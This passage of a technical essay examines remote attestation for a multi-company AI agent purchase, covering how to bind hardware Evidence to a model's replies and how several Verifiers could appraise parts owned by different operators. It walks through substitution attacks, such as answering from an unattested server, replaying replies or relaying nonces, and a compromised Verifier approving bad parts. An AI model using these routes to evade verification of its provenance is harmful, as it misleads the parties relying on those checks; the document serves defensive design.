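E's Verifier has every input, so it can repeat the calculation. The toy rule from the DICE example (multiply by 5, add the next value, and keep the remainder after dividing by 97) shows how this detects a swap. This simplified version uses only the nonce, 17, and the hashes of B's and D's Evidence, 40 and 22. The result is 28 after B and 65 after D, so the chip signs 65. If somebody replaces B's Evidence with a report whose hash is 41, the Verifier gets 29 and then 70. It rejects the bundle because 70 doesn't match the signed 65.

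| What E's Verifier checks | What this rules out |
|---|---|
| AMD's signature and the launch digest of A's machine | A's machine started from an unapproved image |
| The 64 bytes match the recalculated hash | somebody changed an item after A's chip signed, or A sent an old report of its own |
| E's nonce is in B's and D's Evidence | B or D made its report before E asked |
| Intel's and NVIDIA's signatures, and the launch values for B and D | a forged report, or a machine that started from unapproved software |
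| The keys in B's and D's Evidence match keys registered to those firms | a genuine machine that belongs to someone else |
| Every part on A's list that should attest has Evidence | A listed a part and left out its report |

The fifth check matters most if D's sub-agent is public software, because anyone with an Intel server could start the same program and get the same Measurement. A could then pass E's nonce to that copy, and the first four checks would succeed.

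### A known state and an unknown author

If all six checks succeed, E knows that one of B's servers started from approved software and was able to answer after E sent the nonce. Suppose A's agent then asked B's model whether to accept D's price of $95, received the answer "accept", and placed the order. Nothing in the bundle connects that answer to the server described in the report.

The answer could have come from another of B's servers running a cheaper model, even if nobody was dishonest. If B distributes requests evenly among 50 servers behind one address, a request has a 2% chance of reaching the one that attested. The answer could also have come from a different provider or from a script that A wrote. A's measured code could rule out these last two possibilities, but only if somebody has read it and confirmed that it accepts answers solely from B's registered key.

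Two measures would close most of this gap. Both are inferences from how attested keys work on devices.

The first is for B to sign every reply with a key that its virtual machine created and whose hash is in its quote. The signature would have to cover more than the reply:

signature by B's key over ( nonce || H(request) || H(reply) )

Without the request, A could attach an "accept" that B's model gave to a different question. Without the nonce, A could reuse last week's "accept" to the same question. Using the key takes less work than producing a new hardware quote for each reply, because one quote can cover many signatures.

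This would ask several things of B:

- Every server needs its own key, so 50 servers mean 50 quotes to judge.
- The key must stay inside the virtual machine, and the measured software must sign only text that the model on that machine generated. Otherwise, B's server could become what Richardson and colleagues call a signing fool.
- Somebody independent has to be able to read that software and match it to the Measurement.
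- B has to accept that its customers will hold lasting proof of what its model wrote, which they can show to anyone.

The second measure is a connection tied to B's attested key. A could already use such a connection to check B before each call. B would have to terminate its connections inside the virtual machine. If it terminated them at a load balancer in front of its servers, the attested key would identify the wrong endpoint.

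An attested connection convinces A but gives E nothing to check. Once the two ends of an ordinary encrypted connection share keys, either can produce messages that appear to come from the other. E would therefore have to trust A's measured code to have checked the connection and reported the reply accurately. A signed reply avoids this problem because A can't forge B's signature.

Even a signed reply from B doesn't prove that A acted on it. A's agent could collect B's signed "reject" and place the order anyway, or ask three times and attach the most favorable answer. B's code produces the signature, but the connection between the reply and the order depends on A's code.

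### Running the model again

If B's model had public weights, E could try to check an answer without B's help by loading them, giving the model the same input and comparing the new text with the answer. E can't do this if the weights are private.

Random sampling is the obstacle in Sokolov's preprint. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software usually draws one at random. Suppose, for illustration, that a second run draws the same word as the first 95% of the time at each step. A 200-word reply would then match throughout with probability 0.95^200, or about 1 in 28,500, so a mismatch would be normal even if the provider were honest.

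E could instead calculate the probability of the received text under the model. This might expose a crude substitution in a long reply, but many models would give a short reply such as "accept" a high probability.

To make an exact repeat possible, B would have to measure the model, the sampling settings, and the state of the random number generator at the start of the reply. Measuring the generator's seed instead of its state is enough only if the generator restarts from that seed under a fixed algorithm.

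E would also need the same numerical software and hardware. GPUs add many numbers in parallel, and rounding makes the order of addition matter. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each step rounds down, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A difference like this can change which word the software picks, and the rest of the reply continues from that word.

A signature over the reply avoids the problem because it covers the output text, regardless of how the model generated it. Sokolov's experiment used a fixed outcome, so it didn't test a model that samples.

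### How the three views fare

On the view that the agent is already a composite attester, RFC 9999 supplies a binding rule and several ways to meet it. A can comply using the hardware it already has, but this shows E only that A put these reports together for this order. The purchase also requires B and D to sign what they sent. The device standards permit these signatures but leave others to define them.

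The May 2026 version of Kostal and colleagues' draft result profile for Intel virtual machines with NVIDIA GPUs includes a claim, "ear_all_submods_bound", with which a Verifier can report whether all the parts are provably bound to one another. Its values are "true", "false" and "unknown". Relying Parties are expected to release secrets only if every part is bound and trusted.

E wants to see "true" for A, B and D, but the profile's assumptions don't fit them. The profile covers one virtual machine and the GPUs it received at deployment, which must not change afterwards, so the operator must block any attempt to add a GPU while the machine runs. Kostal and colleagues also leave out partial trust and the flow of data within a particular workload, which is what E wants to know about.

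The view that agents need new claims is stronger here, because a link needs a name and an exact meaning. An earlier version of Sokolov's draft, in the IETF's archive, called the action record's reference to the platform's Evidence "exactly such a linking claim" as RFC 9999 allows. The more careful August version states that the reference can contribute to the binding, but that the designer must still protect the whole set against substitution.

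That reference points only to the platform beneath the record. Auditors could use the optional label to match records from different companies, but each producer defines its own label. If A's record and B's signed reply contained the same hash of the reply, E could match them directly.

Having each operator vouch for its own agent can supply part of what the hardware reports lack, though it isn't meant to produce joint Evidence. If D signs its $95 offer with a company key and A forwards the signed offer, E can see that D took part. This needs no TEE, and Firm C could sign its prices the same way. But E would learn nothing about the state of D's sub-agent. If D's enclave instead held the signing key, and D's own authority certified that key, E could see both who made the offer and which software signed it.

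### A test that would decide more

Sokolov lists six cases that an implementation should test: a good platform, a changed measurement, forged platform Evidence, an old quote, a substituted action or outcome, and a mandate that is wrong or already used. The run with Project Veraison's Verifier covered the platform side of the first three. All six cases concern one operator's record and platform, so they would not test the gap between B's state and B's answer.

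A test for the purchase would need A, B and D under separate control, on real hardware, with someone trying at least these four substitutions:

1. B attests on one server and answers from another.
2. A sends its question to a different provider and attaches a new report from B.
3. A attaches a reply that B gave to another question.
4. A passes D's nonce to a copy of D's program on a stranger's machine.

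If E's Verifier rejected all four, that would be good evidence that binding can work across companies, which would support the first two views. The test should also measure the delay that signing adds and record whether B agreed to sign. Sokolov used an emulated TPM and Nguyen and Husain used a simulation, so neither study tested the real hardware. *Proof of Cloud* used real hardware but tied together reports from a single chassis.

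The companies would first have to agree on a linking claim, with a fixed label, a definition of the exact bytes to hash, and a rule for who compares the values. Sokolov's labels are provisional text strings, but EAT's binary encoding requires integer labels, and the draft doesn't yet define a complete profile. Without this agreement, B and E could hash the same reply in different formats, and E's Verifier couldn't tell the resulting mismatch from a swapped reply.

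## Who appraises parts that belong to different operators

If the companies agreed on a linking claim, Supplier E could receive a bundle that ties every report to its order, but someone would still have to appraise the reports. The three views also disagree on who should do that. Appraising Provider B's server requires Reference Values that B has and E doesn't.

### Why one Verifier may not be enough

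For each part it judges, a Verifier needs Reference Values, Endorsements and a policy. The maker of a single-vendor router has all of these for every card. Deshpande and colleagues doubt that any one party will have them for an Attester with parts from several suppliers. They wrote about devices, but their reasons carry over to the purchase:

- Reference Values and policies can be confidential. Changes in the expected hash of B's model would mark its releases, and Firm D's policy might reveal the oldest firmware that D still tolerates.
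- The set of parts changes. Firm A's agent could add a tool tomorrow for which A's usual Verifier has no values.
- Nobody may be able to judge everything, for lack of knowledge or because of complexity, regulation or cost. One Verifier for the whole purchase would have to keep up with AMD, Intel and NVIDIA firmware, B's models and D's software.

According to Deshpande and colleagues, chip makers and integrators both currently run Verifiers, and some organisations run one close to their own machines. Their draft covers how these Verifiers could cooperate, but not message formats or transport. Version 00, still current in late August 2026, mentions no implementation. Sokolov's run with Project Veraison's open-source software used a single Verifier for a single platform, so it doesn't show whether that software could work in any of the patterns below.

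### The hierarchical pattern

Here one Lead Verifier receives all the Evidence and distributes it. If A, B and D each had a Component Verifier, the purchase would go as follows.

1. The Lead Verifier receives the bundle from A (passport model) or from E. If A signed the whole bundle, the Lead Verifier checks that signature and stops if it is wrong.
2. It splits the bundle into A's report, B's reports and D's quote.
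3. It sends each piece to the matching Component Verifier. Firm C has no Evidence, so there is nothing to send.
4. Each Component Verifier applies its own Reference Values and policy, and returns a signed partial result.
5. The Lead Verifier checks these signatures and combines the partial results into an aggregated result. It may add claims and apply a policy of its own.
6. It returns the aggregated result to A or E.

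Deshpande and colleagues specify full trust in both directions. The Lead Verifier holds a trust anchor for every Component Verifier, and each Component Verifier holds one for the Lead Verifier. Component Verifiers' trust in the Lead Verifier matters most when a component's Evidence is unsigned. The Lead Verifier then signs the Evidence before passing it on, and that signature is the Component Verifier's only reason to believe the Evidence is genuine.

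In step 5, the Lead Verifier combines the results once it has them all, and in the draft, each result arrives after a successful appraisal. Deshpande and colleagues don't explain what should happen if D's Verifier rejects the Evidence or never answers.

### The cascaded and hybrid patterns

In the cascaded pattern, the Verifiers form a line. A's bundle might go first to the Verifier that can appraise A's software. That Verifier appraises A's report and forwards the whole bundle, with its partial result, to B's Verifier, which appraises B's report and forwards everything to D's. D's Verifier is last, so it assembles the aggregated result and sends it back along the line. The first Verifier signs it and delivers it to A or E.

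Each Verifier holds trust anchors for its neighbours. E may deal with any Verifier in the line, so Deshpande and colleagues conclude that E must fully trust all of them.

D's partial result passes through B's Verifier on the way back. In the main description, only the first Verifier signs the aggregated result, at the end, so B's Verifier could change D's "warning" to "affirming". To prevent this, the security section recommends, but does not require, that every Verifier sign the results it generates. E would be wise to require it.

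A cascade is also slower. If each Verifier takes 0.2 seconds, three in sequence need at least 0.6 seconds, while a Lead Verifier can query all three at once.

The hybrid pattern combines the two. In the draft's example, the second Verifier in a line acts as Lead Verifier for the rest. A's Verifier could appraise A's machine and then pass the bundle to a specialist Verifier that consults the Verifiers for B and D.

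### How many keys, and for what

A Lead Verifier and n Component Verifiers need 2n trust anchors in total. A line of n Verifiers needs 2(n − 1). If n operators check one another directly, as in the federated design, each stores the keys of the other n − 1, for a total of n(n − 1).

| n | Hierarchical | Cascaded | Direct checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | 12 |
| 10 | 20 | 18 | 90 |
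| 50 | 100 | 98 | 2,450 |

So for A, B and D alone, a Lead Verifier does not reduce the number of trust anchors. The reduction comes at larger scale, when many Relying Parties share the same Lead Verifier. Suppose 1,000 suppliers join the scheme, with the same three Component Verifiers. If every supplier ran its own Lead Verifier, the scheme would need 6,000 trust anchors, and each Component Verifier would store 1,000 keys. With one shared Lead Verifier, the scheme would need 1,006 trust anchors: 6, plus one in each supplier's store.

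The counts treat all trust anchors as equal, although a key can come with limits. Birkholz and colleagues adopt a definition in which a trust anchor is a public key together with data that restrict the kinds of information for which its owner is authoritative. The Lead Verifier could therefore trust D's Verifier only about D's software. The multi-Verifier draft instead requires full trust, which seems a missed opportunity for companies that barely know each other.

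### An attacker who takes over a Verifier

Deshpande and colleagues assume an attacker who can read, alter, replay and delay messages between Verifiers, and who can take over one or more of them. They also assume the attacker never obtains the keys that sign Evidence and results. But someone who controls a Verifier's software can usually make it sign a false verdict without obtaining the key.

Their required measures mostly protect against outsiders. Every connection must be encrypted, with both ends authenticated. Component Verifiers must sign their results, and the proof of freshness must be passed down to them and returned. The Lead Verifier, which they call a single point of failure, must store its keys securely. If the Lead Verifier's own operator wanted bad parts approved, the useful measures would be an audit of its work and an attestation of its software by the other Verifiers, but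 both are only recommended.

The group adopted the draft over objections. Sardar (2026), in *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS*, an individual draft from July, argues that if one Verifier breaks, the whole system breaks, and that extra Verifiers enlarge the Relying Party's trusted computing base (everything that must work correctly for its decision to be sound). Manu Fontaine (2026), in *Re: Call for adoption*, a message to the RATS list, agreed that several Verifiers are necessary but compared them to a chain only as strong as its weakest link. Kathleen Moriarty had replied to Sardar that the group could work out security and privacy considerations after adoption.

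The objection is correct that more Verifiers mean a higher chance that at least one is compromised. If each has an independent 1% chance of compromise in a year, the chance for a Lead Verifier with three Component Verifiers is 1 − 0.99^4, about 3.9%. But someone who takes over D's Verifier can do only limited damage if the Lead Verifier accepts that Verifier's key only for D's software. They can get D's outdated enclave approved, but not a bad server at B. A single Verifier for all the parts is less likely to be compromised, but whoever takes it over can get any part approved. A compromised Lead Verifier is just as dangerous unless it has to forward the Component Verifiers' signed results so that E can check them itself.

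The other complaint was about privacy. Sardar points out that a single-Verifier system shows Evidence to one Verifier, while the hierarchical pattern shows it to the Lead Verifier and the Component Verifiers. In the thread that Deshpande (2026) joined on 23 April, Thomas Fossati answered that several Verifiers could improve privacy if the Lead Verifier only routed the Evidence and couldn't read it. Sardar replied that the version up for adoption had no such mechanism, and Deshpande quoted that version's statement that a carefully designed system prevents any one Verifier from seeing the full set of Evidence.

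The May version does advise encrypting sensitive Evidence for its intended Verifier. If A's bundle had readable labels and encrypted contents, the Lead Verifier could do what Fossati described. But the pattern's steps don't include this. Encryption matters more in a cascade, because the complete bundle passes through every Verifier.

### Who should run the Lead Verifier

Deshpande and colleagues prescribe no method for choosing a Component Verifier, so the Lead Verifier decides which one to ask. It may also apply its own policy to the answers. In the purchase, three kinds of party could be the Lead Verifier. None of the device documents discusses the choice for an agent, so what follows is inferred from the pattern.

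Firm A is the easiest choice for Lead Verifier because it already collects the Evidence and has contracts with B and D. But A wants E to accept the order, and it could pick a lenient Verifier for D or summarize a warning as a pass. If A ran the Verifier inside its measured virtual machine, E could see which program appraised the Evidence. E would still need to see the policy and the list of Component Verifiers, and decide whether it agreed with them.

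Supplier E has the right incentive, since it loses money on a bad order, but it lacks the expertise. It is unrealistic to expect every Relying Party to appraise Evidence, according to the summary of the draft format for Reference Values in the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*. As Lead Verifier, E could leave most of that work to specialists, but the Verifiers for B and D would have to store E's key and answer its requests, and E has no contract with either firm.

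E could take on less work by collecting Attestation Results from several Verifiers and aggregating them itself. *Handling Multiple Verifiers in the RATS Architecture* (Zhang, Labiod and colleagues, 2024), an earlier draft that has since expired, proposed this role for the Relying Party. A could bring three signed results, and E would need only three keys and a rule for combining them. E would still have to check that the results concerned parts that worked on the same order.

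An independent company could serve A, E and thousands of others, which accounts for the saving in keys. But it would be a valuable target for attackers, and its independence would depend on who pays. If buyers such as A pay for verdicts, they will favor a Verifier that approves them, and suppliers will have to watch for this. If suppliers pay, the cost falls on companies that might prefer to ship small orders unchecked.

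### One set of results, two decisions

Deshpande and colleagues give no rule for combining partial results and note that the overall verdict may depend on the Lead Verifier's policy. Suppose the results use the AR4SI tiers. A's machine and B's server are rated affirming, D's enclave gets a warning for old firmware, and nobody can judge C's price tool, so it gets "no conclusion". If A ran the Lead Verifier, A might refuse only parts rated contraindicated. E might want an affirming result for every part that can affect the price.

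| Part | Partial result | Under A's policy | Under E's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's virtual machine | affirming | passes | passes |
| B's model server | affirming | passes | passes |
| D's negotiator | warning | passes | fails |
| C's price tool | no conclusion | passes | fails |
| The order | | accept | refuse |

Both policies are defensible. A could argue that old firmware rarely changes a price, and E could argue that it can't tell whether this is one of the rare cases. The Component Verifiers have done their work correctly, but their results aren't enough to choose between the two policies.

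A mechanical rule would only hide the choice. AR4SI's numbers rise as confidence falls, but "no conclusion" is 0. A Lead Verifier that reported the highest number would return 32 here, a warning. If D then updated its firmware and its result improved to affirming, the highest number would be 2, and the whole order would appear affirming although nobody had examined C. If the Lead Verifier instead treated 0 as the worst value, A's agent could never pass while it used an ordinary web service.

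E can apply its own policy only to the results it receives. If the Lead Verifier sends a one-word result, A's policy has already determined the outcome. If it sends all four partial results with their signatures, E can apply a finer rule of its own. For example, E might accept a warning about D on orders below $1,000, and accept an unexamined price tool if A's measured code rejects prices more than 10% above the last one paid.

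The draft defines the aggregated result as a collection of Attestation Results, which suggests the fuller answer. EAR tokens can hold one appraisal per Attester, so a format for such a collection exists. However, a Lead Verifier is not required to include every partial result, or to list the parts for which it received none.

### When B judges its own model

The chip makers can appraise most of B's server, as Intel's and NVIDIA's services already do for cloud machines, but not the model. If B keeps the model's expected hash secret, only a Verifier that B has given it to can compare it with the Evidence, and the simplest choice is B's own Verifier.

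B would then be Attester, Reference Value Provider and Verifier for the same claim, which RFC 9334 allows. The partial result "model: affirming" would show that the hash B measured equals the hash B expects. If B's management registered the hash of a cheaper model, the result would still be affirming, and E would again be relying on B's unverified claim, much as it relies on A's under Agent Trust Infrastructure.

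Sardar makes a similar criticism of the case for private policies, which the draft's proponents defended at the IETF's 124th meeting as the vendors' intellectual property. Sardar calls relying on such policies blind trust in vendors. That goes too far for B's server as a whole, because Intel's and NVIDIA's results confirm the hardware and the software that measures the model, and those results don't come from B. But buyers of language-model answers still have to take B's word on their main question, which is whether the expected hash belongs to the model B advertises.

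B's signed verdict, like its Endorsement, could still help E in a dispute. If B signed "affirming" after a secret swap, the verdict would be evidence against B.

### Giving the hash to someone else

B could give the expected hash, in confidence, to an independent Verifier, which would check B's Evidence against it and tell E only the outcome. The Verifier could also tell E that the hash matches weights tested by a named outside evaluator, a claim B's own Verifier can't credibly make.

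The arrangement has drawbacks. B must register each new model before putting it into service, or honest servers will fail appraisal. The independent Verifier learns B's release schedule, which Deshpande and colleagues say a provider may want to hide. A Verifier that held many providers' hashes would also attract attackers. Sardar raises this objection to another RATS proposal, in which one party collects Reference Values from many suppliers. An attacker who stole the hashes would cause only a nuisance, since nobody can recover a model from its hash. An attacker who could add a hash to the list would be worse, because they could get any model approved.

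B might offer a middle course and publish a sealed version of the hash, made with a secret value that it never reveals:

seal = H( secret || expected hash )

B's Verifier would put the seal in each result, and E would notice if it changed. This is an inference from how hashes work, and the seal solves only part of the problem. If B uses the same secret every time, its rivals can also see every model change. If B picks a new secret for each result, E can't tell a new model from an old one. E wants to know when the model changes, but B wants to hide that. An independent Verifier can satisfy both by confirming that the model is still one of the tested versions without revealing which.

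### A Verifier that attests itself

E could also have the Lead Verifier attest itself first, an option described in section 7.1 of RFC 9334. E would check that the Lead Verifier runs inside a TEE and that its Measurement matches a program someone independent has read.

Attestation suits a Verifier better than an agent, because a Verifier can be a fairly small, open-source program with no model, tools or prompt. If it runs in a TEE, E can learn from its Measurement that the program compares hashes correctly, and B can learn that it doesn't disclose the hash. An attested Verifier run by an independent operator combines the two remedies and looks like the strongest arrangement available for private models.

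When the Verifier is itself attested, its Measurement may not cover the values and policy that its program loaded, as with the inside Verifier in class 2 of the taxonomy. The Verifier would have to include a hash of its policy in its own Evidence and sign a record of which hashes it received and from whom. Outsiders would also need to be able to rebuild the program, which few deployments allow. E must be able to judge at least this one Attester without help or find another Verifier to do it, and Sardar asks who verifies the Verifier in that case.

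Fontaine proposes that a shared Verifier appraise the component Verifiers, so that cryptographic checks replace institutional trust between them. E would then appraise one Verifier instead of four. The chain of appraisal ends at code that E, or someone E has chosen, has read, and at a chip maker's root key. E would have fewer things to trust, but a compromise of the shared Verifier would affect every decision.

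### What would settle it

The choice of Verifier matters less to the view that each operator should vouch for its own agent than to the other two views. If B and D each run the Verifier for their own parts and E only collects the results, the hierarchical pattern is almost the same as each operator vouching for its own agent, except that chip makers still judge the hardware. Composite attestation is worth the extra work only if someone other than the operator judges the parts that matter. The same is true of new claims about models, because whoever judges a claim needs values to compare it against.

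Whether that happens is mostly a commercial question. The clearest sign would be a large provider of private models giving its expected hashes to an outside Verifier and letting customers rely on the verdicts. If providers accepted this only for public-weight models, or insisted on being their own Verifiers, E would get hardware-backed evidence about B's servers but only a promise about B's model.

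Engineers could settle the rest with tests. One test would give the same partial results to several independently written Lead Verifiers and compare their verdicts. Three parts with four tiers each have only 4^3 = 64 combinations, so each policy owner could publish its full decision table. E could then see before trading where A's table differs from its own. Ten parts have over a million combinations, so the owners would have to publish the rule that generates the table instead.

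In another test, one company would deliberately corrupt a Verifier it runs in a system shared with other companies. The testers could record which false verdicts reached the Relying Party, once with full trust between all the Verifiers and once with each key trusted only for its owner's parts. If the limits contained the damage, Sardar's and Fontaine's objection would apply mainly to the Lead Verifier, and the working group could answer much of it by requiring Lead Verifiers to pass on the signed partial results.
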